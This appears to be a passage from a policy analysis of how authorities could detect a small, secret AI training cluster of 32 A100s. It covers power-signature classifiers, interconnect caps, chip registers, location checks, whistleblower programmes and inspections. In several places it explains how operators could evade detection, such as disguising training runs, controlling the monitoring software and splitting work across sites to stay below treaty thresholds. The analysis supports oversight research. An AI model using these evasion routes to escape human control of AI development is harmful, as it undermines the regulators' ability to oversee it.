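The researchers collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop graphics card to the B200, a data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 ran finished models and 185 did something else, such as scientific simulation, video rendering or cryptocurrency mining. Almost half of the training runs were designed to look like other work. The runs took about 117 chip-hours in total.

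They cut the recordings into 30-second windows and described each with 166 numbers, such as average power, how strongly the readings repeat and how quickly memory fills up at the start. They then classified each window by a vote among 400 decision trees, a method called a random forest. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers, learned from a different sample of the data.

The forest classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It caught 98.9% of the training windows and raised a false alarm on about 3.1% of the others. It did almost as well with five-second windows. Simpler rules wouldn't work, because in a separate test on an H100, 35% of the non-training set-ups used arithmetic and memory in the same proportions as training. The forest succeeds because it uses changes in the readings over time.

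The forest's accuracy also depended on which chips it was trained on. Accuracy was always above 90% when it was trained on one data-centre model and tested on another, but often fell below 50% between consumer cards and data-centre chips. When the forest was trained on eight of the nine models and tested on the ninth, accuracy was above 99% in every case. A regulator with a varied collection of chips could therefore use the method on models it had never sampled.

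Disguised training that the forest had not seen before was harder to identify, with accuracy between 43% and 87% in the most difficult round. On machines with several chips, however, the forest detected at least 99.6% of even unfamiliar disguises, apparently because the data exchanged between chips provides additional evidence.

The reference cluster is nearly the best case for a detector, because each node contains eight 80 GB A100s and the tests included that chip, both alone and in groups of eight. Anyone who received genuine readings from a node while it trained an ordinary language model would almost certainly recognise the training within a minute.

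The main difficulty is getting reliable readings, because an operator who controls the machine also controls the software that reports them. Rahman and Tajdari say that a dependable system needs a protected way to read the measurements, a signature that proves which chip they came from, and a check that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. The A100s that people already own have no such system. Kimpson and colleagues write that the protected readings and trustworthy monitoring software don't yet exist for any chip.

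Rahman and Tajdari tested no chips from before Ampere, the 2020 generation that includes the A100, although the readings are available on Nvidia chips going back to the Pascal generation of 2016. They therefore didn't test the V100 or the T4, and the T4 has already been used to train a language model over slow links. They also didn't test chips from AMD, Huawei or Google. The good transfer between the nine chip models they tested is a reason for optimism about older Nvidia chips, but they didn't measure how well it extends to them.

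The unknown learning method could matter even more than the age of the chips. The forest learned to recognize ordinary training, with its backward passes and updates. A system that learned as a brain does might adjust itself continuously while it worked, with no separate backward pass. Its readings might be unlike any in the collection, and the forest's classification would then be a guess.

False alarms would also be frequent. A day has 2,880 half-minute windows, so at a false-alarm rate of 3.1%, a machine that never trains would set off about 90 alarms a day. Averaging over longer periods would remove many of them, unless the forest repeatedly misclassifies a particular kind of work as training. If a company watched 10,000 machines and only the group's four were training, it would see about 300 false alarms at any moment alongside the four correct ones. The threshold is adjustable, and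 Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to accept more false alarms than a cloud company would.

### Chips in somebody else's data centre

A cloud company owns the computers it rents out. The customer controls the programs but not the hardware or the software underneath them, so the company can take the readings itself, which removes most of the trust problem. Rahman and Tajdari cite a proposal by Lennart Heim and colleagues for such companies to keep records, verify what customers do and, in some cases, enforce rules.

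If the small group rented its 32 chips, the rental company could tell that the group was training something. It might see no reason to act, since training is one of the most common reasons for renting such chips. An American executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required reports only on training runs above 1e26 FLOP, about 800 times what the cluster does in a year. To pick out this run, the company would need to know that the learning method was unusual, and it couldn't learn that from the nine readings. If the group rented from several companies, each would see only its own part of the work.

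Another proposal is to limit the links between chips instead of trying to recognise what the chips do. Separate nodes hardly need to exchange data when a company serves a finished model, but ordinary training needs constant exchange. A low cap on traffic would therefore make large training runs very slow without stopping a company from serving customers. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes a prototype built in July 2026 with two nodes of two A100s each. Aaron Scher of MIRI supervised the project.

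| Work | Average or typical traffic between the nodes |
|---|---|
| Answering questions in text | about 10 kilobytes per second |
| Generating images | bursts of up to 700 kilobytes per second |
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second |
| Low-communication training, 500 steps between exchanges | bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second |

One proposal would limit traffic to one megabyte per second. Ordinary training exceeds that limit more than 2,000-fold. The alarm also caught the low-communication run, even though that run had cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeds the limit, so the rules would have to allow for it.

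Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their version runs on the operator's own machines and depends on the operator's honesty. They tested only four chips, and warn that better low-communication methods might eventually fit under the limit. The limit also has no effect on training inside one node, which matters a great deal here because a 20-billion-parameter model fits in a single node of the reference cluster.

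A link limit could apply to data centres that an agreement already covers and whose owners cooperate, and cloud monitoring could cover rented chips. Neither works for 32 old chips that a group owns and keeps in its own rooms, unless an inspector has found them.

### The record on hidden mining machines

Nobody has published a count of secret AI clusters that the authorities have found, but police and utilities have spent years looking for hidden cryptocurrency mining operations. Miners run specialised computers day and night to earn new coins, and where mining is illegal or electricity is worth stealing, many do so in secret.

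Malaysia has the most detailed figures. Since 2022 the authorities have seized over 75,000 mining machines and arrested 629 people, according to The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) gives 3,049 raids up to May 2026, or about 25 machines per raid.

Police in the state of Johor raided a Bitcoin mining operation in July 2026 that looks a lot like the reference cluster. Malay Mail's *Johor police arrest three, seize 71 Bitcoin mining machines* (2026) reports that they found 71 machines in three rented houses and a rented shop. The operation had run for about a month. Its wiring bypassed the electricity meters, and police and the national utility tracked it down together. The utility put its loss at 67,500 ringgit. Assuming a kilowatt-hour costs about half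 a ringgit, the machines drew about 190 kilowatts, or an average of 47 at each address.

Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026) reports suspected losses of 34,000 ringgit a month combined for two houses that officials inspected in May. That again comes to about 47 kilowatts per house, eight or nine times the draw of one site of the reference cluster. Smaller operations also get caught. In the 18 months to June 2026, Johor police raided 16 premises and seized 158 machines, about ten per address. At the same power per machine, those addresses drew around 26 kilowatts each, close to what the whole reference cluster draws.

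These numbers give a very rough estimate of how much the authorities miss. At the assumed price, losses of 700 million ringgit a year correspond to about 60,000 machines running continuously. Police seize about 17,000 a year. If both figures are right, a machine has a little over a one-in-four chance of being seized in a given year, and most hidden machines could run for as long as the reference cluster needs. But the loss is an estimate, and owners may replace the machines police take.

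Heat helped West Midlands Police find a mine of about 100 machines in an industrial unit near Birmingham, England, in May 2021. People had been visiting the unit at odd hours, and a police drone had picked up a strong source of heat. Police raided it expecting to find a cannabis farm, which also needs a lot of power and ventilation. The miners were also stealing their electricity. Machines of that time typically drew one to three kilowatts, so the unit probably gave off 20 to 60 times as much heat as one site of the reference cluster.

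Iran has cheap, subsidised electricity and requires cryptocurrency miners to have a licence. In June 2021, Tehran's police reported that they had seized 7,000 mining machines in an abandoned factory. The state electricity company has offered rewards to people who report unlicensed mining, which suggests that it doesn't expect to find every site through its meters.

China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining is the hardest test, since few governments have more means of enforcing one. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell to zero in July and August of that year, returned to about a fifth by September, and was still at that level in January 2022. The estimate rests on location data from a few mining pools, through which miners combine their efforts, so the zero and the recovery are both approximate. Even so, a fifth of the world's mining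 drew well over a gigawatt, more power than 40,000 reference clusters would use. Local officials may have tolerated some of it, in which case the figure reflects their willingness to enforce the ban as much as their ability to find machines.

AI training differs from mining in several ways, most of which make a small cluster harder to find than a mine. Miners steal electricity because it is their main running cost, and the theft leaves a gap between the power a utility sends into a street and the amount its customers pay for. The utility has a financial reason to look for that gap. Electricity for the reference cluster would cost about $33,000 a year, a small part of what a research group spends on salaries, and a customer who pays the bill leaves no such gap. The Malaysian authorities have also had thousands of cases to learn from, whereas a secret attempt at human-level learning might be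 the only one of its kind.

Miners are harder to catch in other respects. They can move a machine and switch it on again within hours, and losing a few machines doesn't stop the others from working. A group that needs four sites to work together for a year has to keep all of them running, and one discovered site could lead investigators to the rest. Even the month-long operation in Johor involved a suspected manager, two technicians and four rental agreements.

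## Tracing chips, purchases and people

The suspected Bitcoin miners in Johor had four rental agreements. A group with chips in four places would leave a similar trail of leases, invoices, bank payments and people who know what the machines are for. This trail can lead investigators to an address that they could not identify from satellite images or electricity data. But they need a reason to look, and usually a legal basis, and both depend on whether any rule applies to a project this small.

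### What the rules require of the reference cluster

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the main compute thresholds now in force. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to carry out safety evaluations above 1e25 FLOP. California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports above 1e26 FLOP, with fines of up to $1 million. The reference cluster would need 77 years to reach the first threshold and 770 years to reach the second.

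Both laws rely on what developers report about themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check those reports. This hardly matters for this group, which would not have to report anything. It could train for a year without triggering either law, and no regulator would have a reason to look for it.

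MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter approach. Under its draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet.

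| Threshold in FLOP | Rule | Time for the reference cluster to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1e22 | Draft treaty: new training runs need approval and monitoring | 4 weeks |
| 1e23 | Draft treaty: ban on further training of existing models | 9 months |
| 1e24 | Draft treaty: ban on new training runs | nearly 8 years |
| 1e25 | EU AI Act | 77 years |
| 1e26 | California's SB 53 | 770 years |

The cluster's 1.3e23 FLOP a year is in the range the treaty would monitor. Before starting, the group would have to report its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors would then have to approve the run in writing, on site. They could allow only methods on an official list, which wouldn't include a newly discovered way of learning.

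But a run might not need to be that big. Byrnes guesses two weeks on ten H100s, which is 5e21 FLOP, half the amount at which monitoring starts. If he is right, somebody could train a human-level system from scratch under the treaty's compute thresholds without asking permission. Scher and colleagues set the monitoring threshold at 1e22 FLOP because models of that size have seemed harmless with the methods of 2025, and they say it may have to change. The experiments with child-sized amounts of text, including the longest q0 run, are also below the threshold.

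### Why four linked sites count as one cluster

The treaty also sets a registration threshold based on a cluster's size, regardless of what it trains. In the first version, owners had to register any cluster faster than 16 H100-equivalents and let inspectors monitor it. The reference cluster, at about 10, was exempt.

In April 2026 MIRI added a memory limit. The new wording, given in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. An A100 has as much memory as an H100 but only about a third of the speed, so the reference cluster has 2,560 GB, twice the new limit.

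The limit applies to the reference cluster only if its four sites count as one cluster. Under the treaty, chips belong together if they are in the same place, if the links between the machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they "are networked to perform workloads together". The four sites meet the last condition because they train one model, so the group would have to register. They don't meet the other two, since they are far apart and their connections, at 100 megabits per second each, add up to about a sixtieth of the 25-gigabit threshold.

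An inspector at one of the sites would find eight A100s with 640 GB of memory, well below both limits. Rahman mentions servers of this size as ordinary equipment that the rule should not cover. To enforce the rule, the authorities would have to show that the machine works with three others elsewhere. MIRI acknowledges more generally that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable".

Rahman's simulations, which prompted the amendment, suggest that a determined and well-funded developer could exceed every compute threshold in force or proposed using hardware that the original registration rule would not have covered. He estimates that the memory limit makes this about 50% more expensive, while MIRI, in its April summary of the research, says the cost nearly doubles. Both figures are uncertain because the simulations extrapolate well beyond the experiments they are based on.

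Scher and colleagues say the speed limit might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents, which the reference cluster would exceed. They started at 16 partly because few private individuals own that much hardware, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and partly because small clusters are hard to find. They think 100,000 chips in one place are easy to find, and 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Their timetable gives the authorities one day to register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents and two years for those between 16 and 100, and it marks a single H100 as "Never".

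### Ratings made for a much larger operation

Rahman, who works at MIRI, rated six countermeasures by how well they would work against states and against everyone else, and by how much they would burden innocent people.

| Measure | Against non-state groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
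| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the first four. The ratings are his own judgement and are not backed by detection rates. He also assumes that the opponent is a well-resourced developer with hundreds or thousands of sites. MIRI's summary goes further and describes technicians visiting tens of thousands of sites. An operation of that size needs many staff and a lot of money, and the measures he rates highly work by detecting one or the other.

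The small group needs a few people and much less money. Rahman puts an A100 at $7,000. He multiplies the price of the chips by 1.64 to get the price of complete servers, and by 1.23 again for the rest of the cluster:

32 × $7,000 × 1.64 × 1.23 ≈ $452,000

The group might avoid most of the last factor because it doesn't need to buy a fast network. Either way, a small company could spend this much without anyone thinking it odd.

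### Registers of chips and their owners

Under the draft treaty, each country has 120 days to list every cluster above the registration threshold, with its location, the type and number of chips and, where possible, their serial numbers. It must then update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors have certified its destruction.

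Some owners won't declare their chips, so the authorities compare the declarations with the sales records of chipmakers and server companies. If a supplier's records show a large order from a firm that has declared nothing, an inspector can visit the firm.

Tracing works better for new chips than for old ones. The manufacturer's records show who first bought a chip, but an A100 from 2020 may have had several owners since. Scher and colleagues propose checking only the last few years of sales. They also propose that governments buy chips, including broken ones, or offer owners cheap electricity in a monitored building. Owners with no particular reason to keep their chips would accept these offers, so the remaining chips would be fewer and more suspicious.

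Under the treaty, countries should make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, which would include an eight-chip A100 server, but buyers don't have to register such purchases. Scher and colleagues expect few chips to be unaccounted for once the larger clusters are registered, and think whistleblowers would help to find any new cluster built from them. This is sensible if the danger comes from clusters of thousands of chips. But if 32 chips are enough, a register that accounts for 99.9% of the world's AI chips could still miss many groups.

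The uncertainty about where chips are is already much larger than that. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 H100s would equal the combined speed of 10,000 reference clusters.

### Checking where a chip is

A location check would make a register harder to cheat, because the chip itself would supply evidence of where it is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one popular method. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the time until the answer arrives limits how far away the chip can be:

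distance ≤ speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server's message within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres from that server. Real networks are slower than light, so the chip is usually much closer than that. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area down, but the method is better at showing which country a chip is in than which building.

Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Rahman notes that the location checks he would want don't exist on the chips people already own, and that engineers can't add them later unless the chip has suitable firmware (built-in control software). He expects this gap to last as long as today's chips remain in use. He also argues that the authorities would be alerted if a large number of chips stopped responding, but that 32 would hardly be noticed among ordinary failures.

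TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes the US Chip Security Act as introduced in May 2025. The bill would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before anyone exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. This requirement would not apply to chips that stay in the United States, so it would not cover a group that bought and used its A100s there. Even if those chips could report their location, they would report a permitted one.

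Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that the bill accepts inspections, sworn statements and signals from the chip. The signals are the hardest of the three to evade, and a September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology also found them the cheapest. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could track its chips. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, and Foster says the company never put anything in writing.

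The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed it earlier (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). In November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed has since agreed to put the act in the final defence bill. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

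The law would let the authorities find out where a chip is, but not switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter rule in 2027, under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate and would check it before connecting. Chips that count their own operations would be even more useful, because a regulator could compare the count with a compute threshold. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such counters, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If the work began now, enough would be in use between 2032 and 2034, but the A100s would still have no counters.

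### What the smuggling cases show

Smuggling is the closest thing to a test of whether governments can track chips today. Transformer reports that traders in Shenzhen openly sold H100s, which the United States doesn't allow into China. It also cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found a billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Typically, a company in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, sends them to China and disappears.

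American authorities charged three Chinese nationals in November 2025 with smuggling chips through Thailand and Malaysia, and later charged three other people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks whose deals each exceeded $100 million. That is over 200 times the cost of the reference cluster's hardware.

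Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. None of these prosecutions involves a shipment as small as a handful. The authorities may rarely find shipments that small, or may find them but use their limited staff on bigger cases. Nvidia told *MIT Technology Review* in October that diversion was insignificant. If the company is right, the treaty's estimate of at least 100,000 smuggled chips is far too high. Such a wide disagreement over chips worth billions of dollars suggests that nobody has a good count.

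Unlike a smuggler, a group that buys 32 used A100s in its own country, for use there, also generally isn't breaking a law that an agency has orders to enforce. Investigators in the smuggling cases had a border that the chips must not cross, export papers to check and a list of forbidden buyers, none of which would help them find this group.

### Following the money

Rahman considers financial records very well suited to uncovering secret training. Banks and agencies already look for criminals who try to make payments without attracting attention, and they could audit organisations that seem to be buying undeclared computing equipment. His examples cost from millions to billions of dollars, and he thinks the larger purchases are easy to detect in a market economy.

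The $450,000 in payments would still be recorded in someone's accounts, as would the electricity bills, but an auditor going through company accounts would see many computer purchases of that size. Like the noise sensors described earlier, financial records are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for raising one. An investigator who already had a name could use them to find the other sites, since one group probably pays for all four.

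If the group rented chips instead, the cloud company would know who was paying. Ansari describes proposals to make such companies verify their customers' identities, owners and purposes, much as banks do, though these records would cover only rented chips. In one version, the company adds up the chip-hours each customer uses and raises a warning as the total approaches a threshold. Thirty-two chips running for a year use about 280,000 chip-hours. The company could easily count these, but the warning would have to come at a much lower level than today's laws require.

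### People who might report it

Whistleblower programmes don't need new chips or measuring equipment, so they could begin at once. The usual model is the programme run by the American Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which gives people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. According to Rahman, the programme has recovered billions of dollars. That shows that rewards bring in good information, but it doesn't help much in estimating the share of frauds that go unreported.

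The proposed Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would apply the same idea to chip exports. The Senate has passed it and sent it to the House. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, people whose original information leads to a successful case would get 10% to 30% of the fines collected, and officials would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. A member of the small group could claim the reward only if the group had broken export law. Rahman proposes a parallel programme for unauthorised training runs, but it would need a law making such runs illegal.

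His high rating for whistleblowing rests on the number of people involved. If each of n people has the same independent chance p of reporting the project in a year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person who knows about the project has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, somebody in a group of 1,000 is almost certain to do so. In a group of five, the chance is about 5%. Even if each of the five had a 5% chance of reporting it, the project would stay secret for the year more than three times out of four. These individual probabilities are invented, and people in a small team don't decide independently. They have probably chosen each other because they agree about the work, but one serious quarrel may be enough to make someone report it.

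The draft treaty tries to raise p. It would protect informants and their families, void any contract that forbids them to talk, and offer them asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues also expect that governments would sign such a treaty only if the public were already worried about AI, in which case more people might feel obliged to speak up. These people could include landlords, former colleagues and relatives as well as members. But an outsider has to understand what they have seen, and one noisy server in a room doesn't look suspicious.

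Whistleblowing would therefore be much weaker against this group than Rahman's "High" rating suggests, though it may still be the best chance of detection. The other measures would work only if the authorities found a connection between four ordinary machines, which a member of the group would already know about.

### Inspections

Inspectors can determine whether a building contains chips if they know which building to inspect. Under the draft treaty, a country with credible information about a site can request a challenge inspection. The United States and China must both agree to it, and the host country then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Each country can receive at most 20 such inspections a year.

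That number makes sense for suspected government projects but is far too small for checking thousands of workshops and offices, which would be a job for the domestic police. Malaysia's raids on cryptocurrency miners show that the police can check many more sites, but the electricity company helped them find the addresses.

Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear facilities up to 18 times a year. They stopped the inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Rahman cites the inspections as a precedent, but wrongly says that they took place 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. The inspectors visited bases that the other side had declared, so the inspections are weak evidence about finding undeclared sites.

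The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer match, and Scher and colleagues modelled their rules on it. It lets any member demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no member is known to have done so since the convention took effect in 1997. In 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear material, asked North Korea for access to two suspect sites after receiving intelligence about them, and North Korea refused. Inspections might work better against a small private group, which can't refuse as a state can, but inspectors would first need to know where to look, as the agency did.

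Rahman points out that inspectors at one site might find evidence of the other machines. A group with only four sites also loses more from each discovery than a large network would.

### Watching the researchers

People who could make such a discovery may be easier to track than their hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress. They propose that governments interview such researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

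A researcher who suddenly stops publishing can give away a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. He was right, but he was looking at a small field in which nearly all the leading people had gone quiet at once.

AI is a much larger field. Scher and colleagues count about 70,000 attendees at its main conferences. If, for example, 5% of them stopped publishing in a given year, the list would have 3,500 names, of which three or four might belong to the group. The rest would have changed careers, had children or joined companies that don't publish their research. An analyst could shorten the list by looking for several people with related skills who stopped publishing at about the same time, or for job advertisements that ask for an unusual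 combination of neuroscience and chip programming. No published test shows how well this works.

The group might not be on the list. If Byrnes is right that the method will come from understanding the brain, its discoverers may never have worked for a leading AI company. A list of everyone with basic technical knowledge of AI would include millions or tens of millions of people, by the treaty's estimate. Scher and colleagues accept that an effort to develop another kind of AI "might only involve a few researchers and commonly available hardware", and that intelligence services would find this harder to notice than a large project.

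### Limiting the research itself

Because small projects are hard to find, the draft treaty would also restrict the research that makes them possible. The restrictions would cover methods that greatly reduce the computing needed for general-purpose AI, methods for training outside monitored buildings, and better AI chips. An international body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

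Scher and colleagues say they dislike the idea but see no alternative. Their main argument is based on the estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. The registration threshold would have to fall equally fast to keep the same control over what people can train. Starting from 16 H100-equivalents, it would be about five after one year, two after two years, and 0.6, or two A100s, after three. After that, governments would have to watch ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

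They also worry about sudden advances, which give no warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone brought as much progress as about two ordinary years. They acknowledge that the agreement "would not be robust" to a different kind of AI that needs far less computing. They agree with Byrnes that far more data-efficient methods remain to be found, and they point to people as evidence.

Byrnes, by contrast, expects little from regulation, because once the method is known, tens of thousands of people and organisations could use it. This is a strong objection to controlling chips, and the treaty's case for restricting research starts from much the same concern. It is a weaker objection to stopping the research before anyone finds the method. But such a ban looks hard to enforce if, as Byrnes expects, the important steps come from studying the brain and from toy models, because an official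 would struggle to tell this work from ordinary neuroscience. The draft treaty leaves brain-inspired AI and the mapping of brain connections unrestricted for now, but keeps the option to restrict them later.

Governments and scientists have restricted knowledge before. Since 1946, American law has treated information about designing nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even somebody who has never worked for the government. In 1975, biologists agreed to avoid certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Both cases involved experiments or materials that are hard to handle at home. Cryptography is more like AI research, since it needs only knowledge and a computer. The United States restricted its export as if it were a weapon, but largely stopped in 1996.

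Scher and colleagues reply that a ban doesn't have to stop everyone. Most researchers want a legal job and the respect of their colleagues, so most would leave the field if such work could no longer be funded or published. A small group that carried on would also be hindered, because it depends on ideas that others publish. This argument seems right, and it may be the strongest one for the proposal. But the ban would also make detection harder, because once a whole field has stopped publishing to comply with the law, one researcher's silence is no longer evidence of secret work.
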